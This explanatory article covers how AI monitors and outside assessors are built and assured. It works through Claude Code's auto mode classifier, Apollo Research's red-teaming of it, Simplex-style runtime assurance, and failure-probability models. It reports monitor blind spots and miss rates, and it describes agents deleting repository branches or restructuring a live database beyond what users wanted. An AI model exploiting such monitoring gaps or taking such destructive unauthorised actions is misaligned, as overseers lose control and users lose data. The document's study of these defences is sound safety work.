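# Independent monitoring of AI systems and the assurance a monitor needs

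## What a monitor is and what it means to assure one

Independent monitoring of an AI system means that something other than the system, or someone other than its developer, watches how it behaves. The first kind of monitor is normally software that runs alongside the system, and the second is an outside organisation with access to the developer's products, records or staff. Both kinds of monitoring predate AI. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-argument templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl, point out that aircraft, railways and nuclear plants all use safety monitors, because a monitor reduces the number of parts that need a high degree of trust. Companies have long paid outsiders to check their books. AI developers now borrow from both practices. As in those practices, a monitor can itself fail, so someone has to decide how reliable it must be and what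 evidence would show that it is.

A monitor is a component or organisation that observes another system, called the watched system, and can raise an alarm or trigger a response. A runtime monitor is a technical monitor that checks the watched system while it operates. An outside assessor is an organisation separate from the developer that examines the developer's systems, practices or monitors.

### A coding agent, its monitor and its assessor

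Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is a coding agent, an AI model that reads a software project, edits its files and runs commands on the user's computer. Such an agent can do serious damage without ill intent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents from the company's log, including one in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository, and another in which an agent tried to restructure a live database. The original safeguard was a permission prompt before the agent ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic worries that many users had stopped reading them.

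In 2026 the company added auto mode, in which a runtime monitor approves or blocks the agent's actions in the user's place. The monitor is a classifier, a second AI model. The outside assessor, Apollo Research, is a British AI safety company that had already spent several years testing frontier models, the kind that drive such agents, before their release. Apollo's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes how its staff also tested the monitor, planting failures in real coding sessions to find which ones it would let through. Apollo also sells its own monitor, which complicates its independence.

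### The four parts of a monitor

Four things define any monitor: what it observes, the rule it applies, the response it can trigger, and whom it answers to.

In runtime verification, the branch of computer science that checks programs as they run, the stream of events that reaches the monitor is called a trace. *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI* (Ahrendt, Artho and colleagues, 2019) gives a taxonomy of the field. Auto mode's trace was deliberately limited. At launch, the classifier received the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something, or the output of earlier commands, where a hostile web page could hide instructions. Anthropic tried including both, and the classifier did worse on a test set of real dangerous actions. But if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, a classifier with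 this limited trace cannot tell whether the agent looked the name up or invented it.

A monitor also cannot detect some errors, however well it is built. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, models a monitor with three possible verdicts: the rule holds, the rule is broken, or the observations so far do not settle it. He then considers toy systems containing an error that the monitor cannot observe directly. If every error eventually leads to some visible event that never occurs otherwise, the monitor can infer the error, though the wait may be arbitrarily long. If the visible events look the same with and without the error, no monitor can detect it. Auto mode has a blind spot of this sort by choice, because edits to files inside the project folder skip the classifier to save time. The reasoning is that programmers can review those edits later through version control.

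The rule may be written down or implicit in a general understanding of what the system should do. Auto mode mixes the two. It ships with more than twenty written rules that block actions such as mass deletion, switching off logs or sending internal data to outsiders, along with a few exceptions. The classifier must then judge whether the user authorised the action. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but then accepted some remark of the user's as consent. A user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change, for example, has not agreed to overwriting the project's shared history. Apollo Research also faced the question of what counts as informed consent when a session runs for hours or days.

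*Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) distinguishes monitors that issue a verdict without intervening from monitors that counter bad behaviour before it happens. Auto mode is the second kind. It blocks the action and returns a reason, and the agent looks for another route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it brings in the human, or ends the process if there is no human to ask. According to the trade publication SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents checked tens of millions of sessions over five months, but only after the fact. An alarm could therefore start an investigation but could not stop the action that triggered it. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which compares approval systems for coding agents, includes one that has no approver and only summarises what changed after each command. Apollo's testers asked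 whether a blocking monitor should act when the agent introduces a risky change or when the agent runs or publishes it. Blocking early stops a lot of harmless work, while blocking late leaves few chances to catch anything.

The taxonomy in Ahrendt and colleagues has no heading for the fourth part, but it matters as soon as organisations are involved. Anthropic writes the fixed portion of the classifier's instructions, while users may edit the block rules and exceptions. OpenAI's more serious alerts went to its own safety and security staff. Apollo gave its findings to Anthropic, which chose what to do about them. An auditor might report to a company's board or to a regulator. The same observation can have different consequences depending on who receives it and who can ignore it.

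### Monitoring, evaluation, audit and certificate

People use these words loosely, and the differences are mostly about time and scope. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies, defines an evaluation as any activity that measures or characterises an AI system or the organisation operating it. Apollo's two-week pilot was an evaluation. An audit is wider and more formal. A qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. An audit of the coding-agent case would cover the classifier's error rates, who at the company can loosen the rules, and whether anyone reads the logs.

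Continuous monitoring lasts as long as the monitored system runs. The classifier monitors continuously by checking each action as it comes. Brundage and colleagues use the phrase at a higher level, to mean ongoing observation of a system or company for changes that would invalidate an earlier audit. They want it alongside periodic deep assessments and reviews after major events such as a new release or a serious incident.

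A certificate states that something met a standard when it was assessed, and it remains in place afterwards. That is a problem for AI products, where by the same proposal's estimate a correct audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. The proposed remedy is a certificate that states its assumptions and lapses automatically when one of them stops being true. Auto mode would test such a scheme quickly, because Anthropic changed the classifier in response to Apollo's attacks, and a certificate for the old version would have provided little evidence about the new one. Apollo expects to repeat its tests when new monitor versions ship or when the agents become more dangerous.

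### Miss rate and false alarm rate

The miss rate is the share of the watched system's failures that the monitor does not catch. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable behaviour that it flags. (Anthropic calls these the false-negative and false-positive rates.) Neither rate is enough to judge a monitor on its own, since a monitor that flags everything has a miss rate of zero and one that flags nothing has a false alarm rate of zero.

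Auto mode's two-stage classifier shows the trade-off between missed dangerous actions and false alarms. The first stage is a fast yes-or-no filter, tuned to block uncertain cases. It missed 6.6% of a set of real dangerous actions and flagged 8.5% of ordinary ones. A slower second stage reconsiders whatever the filter flagged, which reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%.

How much a false alarm matters depends on the response. In auto mode it usually leads to one retry. In a vehicle the effect could be worse, and Bloomfield and colleagues list overzealous monitors among the ways the wider system can become unsafe. Even with a low false-alarm rate, most alarms can be false if dangerous actions are rare. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 acceptable actions and ten dangerous ones. A monitor with a 0.4% false-alarm rate and a 17% miss rate would raise 40 false alarms and about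 eight true ones, so roughly five in six alarms would be mistaken.

The miss rate also depends heavily on which failures go into the test. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test of auto mode, used tasks that made the user's aim clear but deliberately left the permitted target or scope ambiguous. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a secondary summary, gives the stress test's counts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds figures from Apollo's attacks and from a study with paid testers.

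| Test cases | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% | not measured | Anthropic |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% | not measured | Anthropic |
| 10,000 real actions by agents of Anthropic staff | not measured | 0.4% | Anthropic |
| Apollo's attacks, before and after Anthropic's fixes | 12%, then 7% | not given | Anthropic |
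| 1,053 dangerous commands in the paid-tester study | 11% | not given | Anthropic |
| 253 actions on ambiguous tasks | 81.0% | 19.8% | BestHub |
| The 160 of those actions that reached the classifier | 70.3% | 31.9% | BestHub |

These are not readings of one constant. The classifier changed between some of the tests, and the cases range from blatant theft of data to honest confusion over which of two jobs the user meant. The last two rows also separate a bad judgement from a gap in coverage. Of the 115 misses behind the 81%, the counts imply that 51 never reached the classifier, so no improvement to its judgement would have caught them. (An AI model from Anthropic did the grading there, with human checks, so the figures deserve some caution.)

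The 17% miss rate is the figure closest to everyday use, but it is based on only about nine misses in 52 cases. Those cases were not a random sample, and even if they had been, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 9% to 30%.

How good these rates are depends on the alternative. In the paid-tester study, a research vendor replaced one permission prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The human testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode caught 89%. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake, and Anthropic had a product to promote. Still, the gap is large, and the testers got worse as they saw more prompts.

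### Assurance and its levels

Assurance is justified confidence that a system meets a stated claim, together with the evidence behind that confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues break it into a claim about the system, some evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Apollo's 7% is evidence, and part of it came from attacks Anthropic had never had access to, so there is a fair argument that the fixes help against new, similar attacks. It does not support the claim that auto mode misses 7% of dangerous actions in ordinary use, and Anthropic warns against reading it that way. Bloomfield and colleagues also ask for the reasons to doubt each claim, which they call defeaters. For a coding monitor, obvious defeaters would be that the test set is too small, the developer has since replaced the agent's model, or the agent and the monitor fail on the same inputs.

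Safety engineers and auditors grade assurance differently. Safety engineers grade the rigour of the work behind a component, using safety integrity levels (SIL) in industry, automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) in cars, and development assurance levels (DAL) in aviation, which run from A, the strictest, to E. Auditors grade how much confidence their examination can support, and offer "limited assurance" or the stronger "reasonable assurance".

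On either scale, a system's required level is easy to confuse with its achieved level. The required level is the assurance the system needs, given how severe the possible harm is, and the achieved level is the assurance that the evidence supports. An agent with the password to a hospital's records has a high required level from its first day, whether or not anyone has tested it.

No one has established the achieved assurance level of most AI models. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, found no broadly accepted technique for working out how often a machine-learning component fails in ways that matter for safety, and no agreed approach to demonstrating its achieved assurance. Their paper is more than three years old and concerns neural networks in aircraft. But the models inside coding agents are also neural networks, and their tasks are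 far less predictable than an aircraft sensor's, so their assurance level is probably no easier to establish.

Whether a monitor may be less assured than what it watches depends on what the question means. If it is about required levels, the usual answer from aviation is no. Fenn and colleagues describe a typical arrangement in which a simple monitor must meet level A and the complicated function it watches only has to meet level C, because the monitor keeps the function's errors from doing harm. The rules are more complicated than this, but their general direction is clear.

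Often the agent has no achieved level to compare the monitor's against. A fixed rule that blocks every command to delete a database is ordinary software, and engineers know how to build an assurance case for it, so its level could easily be better established than the agent's. Auto mode's classifier, however, ran at launch on Claude Sonnet 4.6, itself a large AI model with no agreed achieved level, so neither the classifier nor the agent has a level to compare. It is more useful to ask whether the evidence for the monitor meets the level its own job requires. For a monitor guarding a production database, 52 real cases would be very little evidence.

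## How runtime monitors are built

The simplest way to use a neural network in an aircraft is to connect it directly to the controls, with no monitor. Safety then depends entirely on the network, and Fenn and colleagues doubt that this is acceptable unless the safety requirements are minimal. Most alternatives build on designs that engineers first developed for conventional hardware and software.

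### From disconnection to runtime assurance

The most basic monitor can only disconnect the function it watches. It reads the same inputs as the function and checks whether the output is a credible response to them. If it isn't, the monitor cuts the output off or marks it invalid so that downstream equipment ignores it. If a network estimated an aircraft's height, for example, the monitor could reject a jump of a thousand feet in a tenth of a second. This protects against wrong or badly timed outputs only when the error is large enough to detect, so a plausible height that is 200 feet off would pass. Nothing replaces the function once it is disconnected, which may be acceptable for a warning display but not for the controls that keep the aircraft level.

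A backup is a second function that takes over when the first one stops. It may match the first function or offer only a "limp home" capability. The simplest version of this design has no separate monitor, so the first function has to detect its own failure, suspend itself and alert the backup. This is difficult for a neural network, because one that mistakes a lorry for open sky keeps producing outputs as usual, sometimes with high confidence, and doesn't alert the backup.

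In runtime assurance, a trusted monitor watches an untrusted function, and a switch hands control to a trusted backup when safety is at risk. Engineers call the original version the Simplex architecture. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) begins with a case from May 2016, when a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. Its automatic ground-collision system detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The untrusted function in this case was the pilot. This made no difference to the design, because the monitor needed only the aircraft's path, not the reason for it.

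The difficult part is deciding when to switch. Hobbs and colleagues separate states that break no rule at present from states that are actually safe. For a car approaching a wall, the constraint set, C_A, contains every state in which the car has not hit the wall. A car two feet away and moving at 100 miles an hour is still in C_A, but no brakes can save it. The safe set, C_S, is a part of C_A that the system never leaves while a suitable controller, such as the backup, is in charge:

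x(t₀) ∈ C_S ⇒ x(t) ∈ C_S for all t ≥ t₀

Here x(t) is the state of the system at time t. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs v²/16 metres to stop from a speed of v metres per second, or about 125 metres at 100 miles an hour. If the monitor and brakes take half a second to respond, the car needs another 22 metres. The monitor has to act before the car leaves the safe set C_S, long before anything visibly goes wrong. Better brakes enlarge the safe set, so a more capable backup allows the watched function to operate in more states.

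Some designs leave the watched function in charge instead of switching away from it. A filter replaces any unsafe command with the closest one that keeps the system safe, which avoids abrupt handovers. A related method for cars corrects the output of a vision system that draws a box around each object it detects. The method enlarges each box by a proven margin so that it always contains the whole object. Fenn and colleagues point out that this helps only when the vision system has detected the object, because a missed pedestrian has no box to enlarge.

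Runtime assurance is attractive because the safety argument does not depend on the monitored function, so a developer can replace the network with a bigger one without repeating the proof. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the network itself, and they warn that the guarantee rests on a mathematical model of the vehicle. The guarantee no longer holds if the real vehicle differs too much from the model.

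Fenn and colleagues are more sceptical about neural networks in particular. Current aviation practice gives a runtime assurance design full credit at the highest level only if the monitor detects every failure condition of the watched function under all operating conditions, and no failure of the function can cause the monitor to fail. Engineers may be able to meet the second requirement by isolating the monitor from the function, but it is unclear whether anyone can meet the first. Even isolation takes care. For example, if ordinary software cleans up a camera image before it reaches both the network and the monitor, that software needs as much assurance as the monitor, because an error in it could corrupt the input to both.

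### Where the monitor looks

*Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021), a survey of robot vision, sorts monitors by whether they examine the network's inputs, its outputs or the activity inside it. Fenn and colleagues add a category for monitors that have their own sensors.

| What the monitor reads | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Flags an image unlike those the network trained on | Can warn before a wrong output exists | An unusual input is not always a dangerous one |
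| Outputs | Rejects a steering command that is too sharp for the speed | Needs no account of how the network works | Needs a definition of a safe output, often without knowing the input |
| Internal states | Compares activity inside the network with records of past successes and failures | Shows how the network handled this particular input | Needs access that a supplier may refuse |
| The world, through separate sensors | Uses a light sensor to rule out a daytime vision system at dusk | Does not rely on the network's own sensors | Covers only conditions that engineers already know to be harmful |

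*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) argues for judging a monitor by how many of the network's wrong predictions it catches. Much of the research on input monitors instead tries to detect out-of-distribution data, meaning data unlike the network's training data. The paper objects that a network can read an unfamiliar image correctly and misread a familiar one.

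Researchers also disagree about whether a monitor should have separate sensors. Fenn and colleagues cite a 2020 proposal by Jha, Rushby and Shankar, who expect the main system's perception to be better resourced than the monitor's and would therefore give both the same sensors. The monitor would then have a better view, but it would share the weaknesses of the main system's sensors. In the general form of runtime assurance, the monitor reads the main system's inputs and outputs together. This is probably the sensible default, because a monitor can't judge an output such as "brake gently" without knowing what is in front of the car.

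### The four needs of a monitor

Every monitor needs a rule it can check, access to the relevant information, enough time to act, and a safe state to fall back on. Machine learning makes all four harder to provide.

For an industrial robot, the rule can be simple. In an example from Ferreira and colleagues, a mobile platform must not collide with a human. Engineers can check this by comparing the platform's braking distance with the distance to the nearest object that a laser detects. Emergency braking in a car is harder, because the car should stop for a pedestrian but only slow a little for a moving vehicle. A laser cannot distinguish the two, and a car that stopped for everything would be almost useless. A camera records the difference, but no simple rule about pixels separates pedestrians from vehicles, which is why the car uses a neural network in the first place.

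Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, observe that developers turn to machine learning when they cannot program a function directly. The specification that a monitor would normally check against is therefore missing too. Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023), in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, found the same problem when they interviewed ten people with experience of safety-critical machine learning, mostly in the car and telecommunications industries. Five had trouble defining the measures and limits that a monitor should use. A network's confidence score was the obvious candidate, but nobody could say how it related to whether the network's output was correct. "We say confidence, that's really important. But what can actually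 go wrong here?" asked one safety manager. Ten interviews cannot show how common these problems are, but the complaints are specific enough to take seriously.

Giving a monitor the facts it needs takes more than adding sensors. With conventional software, engineers trace how a fault in one part spreads and place checks along the route. Four of Heyn's interviewees could not do this because they could not see inside the network. When an automated vehicle misbehaved, a test engineer could not tell whether it had misclassified an object, planned badly or failed to carry out a good plan. Some of this opacity is commercial, since the same engineer's company bought its network from a supplier that would not disclose the details. Even engineers with full access may not have thought of the dangerous inputs. Fenn and colleagues note that many detectors for unfamiliar inputs are themselves machine-learned,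 so a monitor that uses one has the same problem as the system it checks.

Timing depends partly on hardware. Cars have limited computing power, and Heyn's interviewees worried that a monitor would slow the system it was supposed to protect. Fenn and colleagues warn that if a network on specialised chips runs faster than its conventional monitor, the monitor may check an output against data from the wrong moment.

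Stopping does not always put a car in a safe state, since stopping in the fast lane of a motorway or inside a tunnel may be more dangerous than continuing. In *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*, Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018) therefore want a backup that can do more than brake. It should be able to drive at least well enough to reach the roadside, using simple, predictable methods, and it only needs to work for a short time. If the backup itself fails, they say the car should end its journey safely rather than carry on without protection. The standard Simplex design assumes that engineers can determine in advance the range of states from which the backup can recover, but they cannot list every situation that might arise on an open road.

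If a conventional backup could do everything a neural network does, the system would not need the network for safety. Fenn and colleagues discuss a collision-avoidance system for drones in which neural networks handle most situations and a lookup table covers those where they perform badly. The networks there mainly save memory and power. In most other applications the backup is worse than the network, so an overcautious monitor could leave the system running on the backup, and performing worse, much of the time.

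One of Heyn's interviewees objected that safety had moved from the model to the monitor "and it shouldn't be". Hobbs and colleagues would call that separation the purpose of the design, but they also do not want an untested network behind the monitor. Heyn and colleagues propose dividing the safety requirements between the model and its monitor, which they hope would make monitors lighter and less restrictive. It would also bring back the problem of showing that the model meets its share.

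### Synergistic Simplex

An overcautious monitor often lacks information that the system it watches already has. Safety standards normally keep a learned component's output out of the safety layer, because an error in the component could then spread to that layer. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) work out when a monitor can use such outputs without losing its guarantee.

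The starting point is an earlier design called Perception Simplex, which protects a self-driving car when its neural network misses an obstacle. The monitor uses lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and a conventional algorithm that finds objects from their shape. The algorithm always detects an obstacle at distance x if its height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. The designers use this to calculate a speed at which the car can always stop in time. But the monitor has no information about where the lanes are and can respond only by stopping the car completely, so a vehicle parked in the next lane can make the car stop.

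Synergistic Simplex adds two-way communication between the network and the monitor. When the network proposes an unsafe action, the monitor sends back the constraint that the action would violate, such as the location of an obstacle, and requests another proposal. The car follows the second proposal if it passes the check; otherwise, the monitor applies its own safe action. This preserves the guarantee because every action has either passed a reliable check or come from the trusted backup.

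Communication in the other direction, from the network to the monitor, is riskier. The monitor uses the network's estimate of the lane boundaries to determine how much an obstacle matters. An obstacle in the car's own lane triggers the brakes, while one in the next lane only makes the car ease off the accelerator. Bansal and colleagues prove that the monitor keeps its guarantee if this information comes from a function that is independent of the function being monitored, meaning that neither feeds into the other. Lane detection and obstacle detection meet this condition because both read the sensors but neither uses the other's result. The monitor may not use information from anything upstream of obstacle detection, because a single fault there could then corrupt both the detector and its monitor. The proof also excludes using information from anything downstream, because that would create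 a loop.

The guarantee itself is narrow. It covers a failure of obstacle detection when everything else works, including the sensors, the brakes and lane detection. Obstacles must be stationary or moving away. When lane detection fails too, the borrowed information has a cost. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault leads to a system failure, f₂ the same for an unchecked obstacle fault, and f₃ the probability that a lane fault spreads to the monitor. If both functions are faulty, the probabilities of system failure are:

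- with no monitor, f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂
- with Perception Simplex, f₁
- with Synergistic Simplex, f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃

With illustrative values of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, these come to 90%, 50% and 70%. Bansal and colleagues reply that a car unable to find its lane is already in danger and was never within the guarantee. That is true, but when the network both misses an obstacle in the car's lane and misplaces the lane boundary, the older design would have braked and the new one only slows down. How often this happens depends on whether the two faults tend to occur together. In the experiments, one end-to-end driving model produced both outputs, so "neither feeds the other" is a weaker kind of independence than it may sound. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, advise developers to measure such correlations where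 they can instead of assuming there are none.

The main tests used a driving simulator with no traffic and clear daylight, and each combination of design and scenario had ten runs. Bansal and colleagues made the network behave as if it had missed a stationary obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the unmonitored car hit it every time, while both monitored designs stopped every time. When the obstacle was nearby in the next lane, no car hit it, but Perception Simplex finished the route in only one of ten runs. Synergistic Simplex, using the lane information, finished seven. The unmonitored car finished all ten, and about five seconds faster.

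The driving model in these tests could not accept constraints, so the monitor's requests for a new plan were tested in a separate simulator. There the car got past an obstacle in its lane in 29 of 39 runs, typically because it had begun to change lanes before the monitor needed to brake. These results are encouraging for a design that gives up a little protection to be much more useful, but the samples are small, and nobody has yet tested both directions of communication in the same car.

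### Monitors for software agents

The same designs apply to coding agents as to aircraft. *ADMITBench (2026)*, a test of language models that advise industrial operators, cites Simplex as a precedent for treating the model as untrusted at the point where its proposal would take effect. It does not claim Simplex's formal guarantee, and few agent monitors could, because a flight-control proof relies on equations of motion and there is no equivalent for what an email or a database command will do. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents (2026)* regards adapting Simplex to agents as an open question, because an agent's failures come from faulty reasoning and broken protocols rather than hardware faults or explicit logic errors.

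Blocking an action before it runs is the closest match to the classic design. *Soteria (2026)* describes a monitor that holds a verified plan of the permitted steps. In one trace, an agent processing a cancellation tried to skip a required check. The monitor rejected the call and listed the actions available at that stage, and the agent then followed the plan. Claude Code's auto mode similarly returns a reason with each block. As in Synergistic Simplex, the watched system gets a chance to correct itself before a more drastic intervention. *Soteria*'s monitor also checks the result after a permitted action has run and halts the agent if the result breaks the plan's conditions, which can prevent further mistakes but not the one it found.

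Reviewing afterwards lets the reviewer examine what actually happened. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required (2026)* argues that an agent needs more than one layer of checks, because different properties can be checked at different stages. A monitor can check early whether a plan matches the user's intent, but only later whether it fits the actual state of the environment. A monitor that watches one agent at a time will also miss some violations. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies (2026)* gives the example of two agents that share a $100,000 budget and together overspend it, although each checked its own spending and found it acceptable. A monitor that saw both proposals before approving either would catch this.

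Whether a monitor blocks an action or leaves it for later review should depend mainly on whether someone can undo the action. Later review doesn't delay the agent and is reasonable for an edit to a file under version control, but it is a poor safeguard for a payment or a deleted database. Monitors can also try to gain time by predicting violations. *ProbGuard (2025)* models an agent's run as a series of states with probabilities of moving from one to another, so that a monitor can respond to a likely violation before the agent proposes it. The monitor will therefore sometimes respond to violations that would never have happened.

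A safe state is harder to define for an agent halfway through a task than for a car. If a monitor stops an agent that has moved half of a company's customer records to a new database, the company is left with two incomplete databases, and stopping has arguably made things worse. *SafeHarness (2026)* saves regular checkpoints so that it can restore the agent to an earlier state after an attack, and the agent can continue with reduced abilities until it recovers. The checks that need the least computation run first. The system checks whether the agent has permission to make a call, and only then uses a second language model to judge whether the call is safe.

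Checkpoints work well for files and settings that the system controls, but they cannot recall an email, reverse a payment or make a leaked password secret again. For an agent, the safe set would therefore be the states from which someone can still restore an acceptable situation. An agent that deletes the old database before anyone has checked the new copy may have left that set without breaking any rule, like the car two feet from the wall. A monitor with a suitable rule would block the deletion until someone had checked the copy, even if the user had approved the migration as a whole.

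## Calculating how much safety a monitor adds

Once a monitor is running, its developer will want to know how much safer the whole system has become. Suppose a coding agent fails on one task in 1,000 and its monitor misses one failure in 100. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of tasks that go wrong without an alarm:

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

Over a million tasks, the agent would fail 1,000 times and the monitor would miss ten of those failures.

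The calculation is right only if the monitor also misses 1% of the failures this agent actually produces, which may be harder to spot than those in the monitor's test. If it misses 30% of the real failures, 300 go unseen in the million tasks, or 3 in 10,000. That is thirty times as many as the number calculated from its test score.

A 1% false alarm rate also produces many false alarms over a million tasks. The agent completes 999,000 of the tasks acceptably, so the monitor raises 9,990 false alarms alongside 990 real ones, and only 9% of its alarms are real. (With the 30% miss rate, 6.5% are real.) A reviewer who spent five minutes on each alarm would need about 915 hours, including more than 830 hours on false alarms.

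*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three separate measures of a monitor's effects. Safety gain is the improvement over the same system without a monitor, residual hazard is the danger that remains, and availability cost is the useful operation that the monitor prevents. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies these measures to a vision system for landing aircraft. Two monitors together cut the residual hazard from 0.202 to 0.127, at an availability cost of 0.275. One of them checked for unfamiliar images, and in fog it could reject images that the vision system would have read correctly.

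### Why the two rates cannot simply be multiplied

Software can be given a probability of failure even though a program that fails on some input will normally fail on it every time. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain in *Modelling software design diversity* that the randomness comes from the inputs, because nobody knows which one the program will meet next. Engineers call each occasion on which a system has to act a demand. The probability of failure on demand, or pfd, is the combined probability of all the demands that the system would handle wrongly. It depends on the setting as well as the software, so the same program can be reliable for one customer and unreliable for another.

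If the same tasks are hard for two programs, the programs fail together more often than the product of their failure rates. In the example above, suppose that 1% of tasks are hard. The agent fails on 10% of the hard tasks and never on the easy ones, so its overall failure rate is one in 1,000. The monitor would miss a failure on 30% of the hard tasks and about 0.7% of the easy ones, which averages 1%. A tester who planted failures evenly across all the tasks would therefore report a miss rate of 1%, but the monitor would miss 30% of the agent's real failures because they all happen on hard tasks.

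Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), developed a general model of this effect. In their model, the probability that parts A and B both fail on a random demand is:

P(both fail) = pfd_A × pfd_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here θ_A and θ_B are difficulty functions. For each demand, θ_A is the probability that a program developed in the same way as A would fail on it, and θ_B is the same probability for B. The covariance is positive if the two functions tend to be high on the same demands. In the example the product is 0.00001 and the covariance is 0.00029, so nearly all of the risk comes from the covariance, which simple multiplication leaves out.

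If the demands that are hard for one program are easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the probability that both fail is lower than the product of their individual failure probabilities. This can't happen when both programs come from the same development process, because their difficulty functions are then identical and the covariance becomes a variance, which is never negative. Littlewood and Miller showed that different development methods can make joint failures less likely. However, the covariance is hard to estimate for a real system. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes the earlier, single-process version of the model as essentially conceptual for that reason.

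The experimental evidence comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer takes a majority vote. The method assumes that the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested this with 27 versions of one program. Each version ran on a million test cases, according to the engineer Jack Ganssle, who quotes the paper's conclusion on his blog. The results ruled out independence at the 99% confidence level for this particular problem. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, report that the versions were extremely reliable individually, but that several failed on the same input substantially more often than expected.

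A second version can still help. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, read the 1986 experiment as showing that the benefits can be considerable on average. They also point to Airbus flight controls, whose diverse software had apparently flown for many years without a critical failure. But neither the average nor the flight record gives a figure for a new system before anyone uses it. The question is topical again because language models make extra versions cheap to write, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with this. Whether AI models share errors is a separate question, but the 27 human-written versions did, so we shouldn't assume that AI models don't.

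### A monitor that might be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to avoid estimating the covariance for one kind of design. The idea came from difficulties in assessing Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant, in the early 1990s. The plant has two protection systems, and either can shut the reactor down. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, partly because it also tests its own hardware and manages its spare components. The secondary system does much less and is hard-wired, so it doesn't depend on software.

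Nobody thought it plausible to claim that the primary system's software had no faults. According to Littlewood and colleagues, the system's original target was a pfd of one in 10,000. A later study found that one in 1,000 would still leave the plant's risk tolerable, and the regulator accepted that figure. The secondary system, however, was simple enough that one could claim it had no design faults. A regulator would hardly accept this as certain, but might accept it as probable.

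Littlewood and Rushby call such a system "possibly perfect", where perfect means that it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it operates. A system can meet its written specification and still be imperfect, because the specification may be wrong. They interpret the probability of imperfection as the share of programs with a critical fault among all those that the same development process might have produced for the same problem.

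Let p_A be the probability that the complex part fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that the simple part is imperfect. Each demand then falls into one of four cases:

1. The complex part works and the simple part is perfect, so the system is safe.
2. The complex part works and the simple part is imperfect. The system is still safe, because one working part is enough.
3. The complex part fails and the simple part is perfect, so the simple part brings the system to safety.
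4. The complex part fails and the simple part is imperfect. The system may fail.

The system can fail on a demand only if the complex part fails and the simple part is imperfect. An imperfect simple part might still handle that demand correctly, but Littlewood and Rushby conservatively assume that it fails whenever the complex part does. The probability of system failure is then at most the probability that the complex part fails and the simple part is imperfect.

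These two events are independent once p_A and p_B are known. Whether the simple part has a fault is a fixed fact about it, which doesn't change from one demand to the next. Learning that it has one therefore reveals nothing about whether the complex part will fail on today's demand. So the probabilities can be multiplied after all:

P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B

If the complex part fails once in 1,000 demands and the simple part has a one in 100 chance of being imperfect, the bound is one in 100,000. This matches the figure at the start of this section but now allows for hard cases. It also requires a much stronger claim about the monitor. A monitor that misses one failure in 100 is certainly imperfect, so its p_B is 1 and the bound is no better than it would be without a monitor.

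Auto mode's classifier is known to miss some cases, so it gets no credit under the formula, and the only way to estimate how much safety it adds is to measure it. A fixed rule that blocks database deletions has a better chance of being perfect, provided that someone can list every command that deletes a database.

### The assessor's own uncertainty

An assessor never knows p_A and p_B exactly and only has beliefs about them. These beliefs may be linked even though the two events are independent. For example, an assessor who sees the complex part fail in testing may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, and so trust the simple part less too. If the beliefs rise and fall together in this way, the average of p_A × p_B is larger than the product of their averages, so multiplying the averages is again too optimistic.

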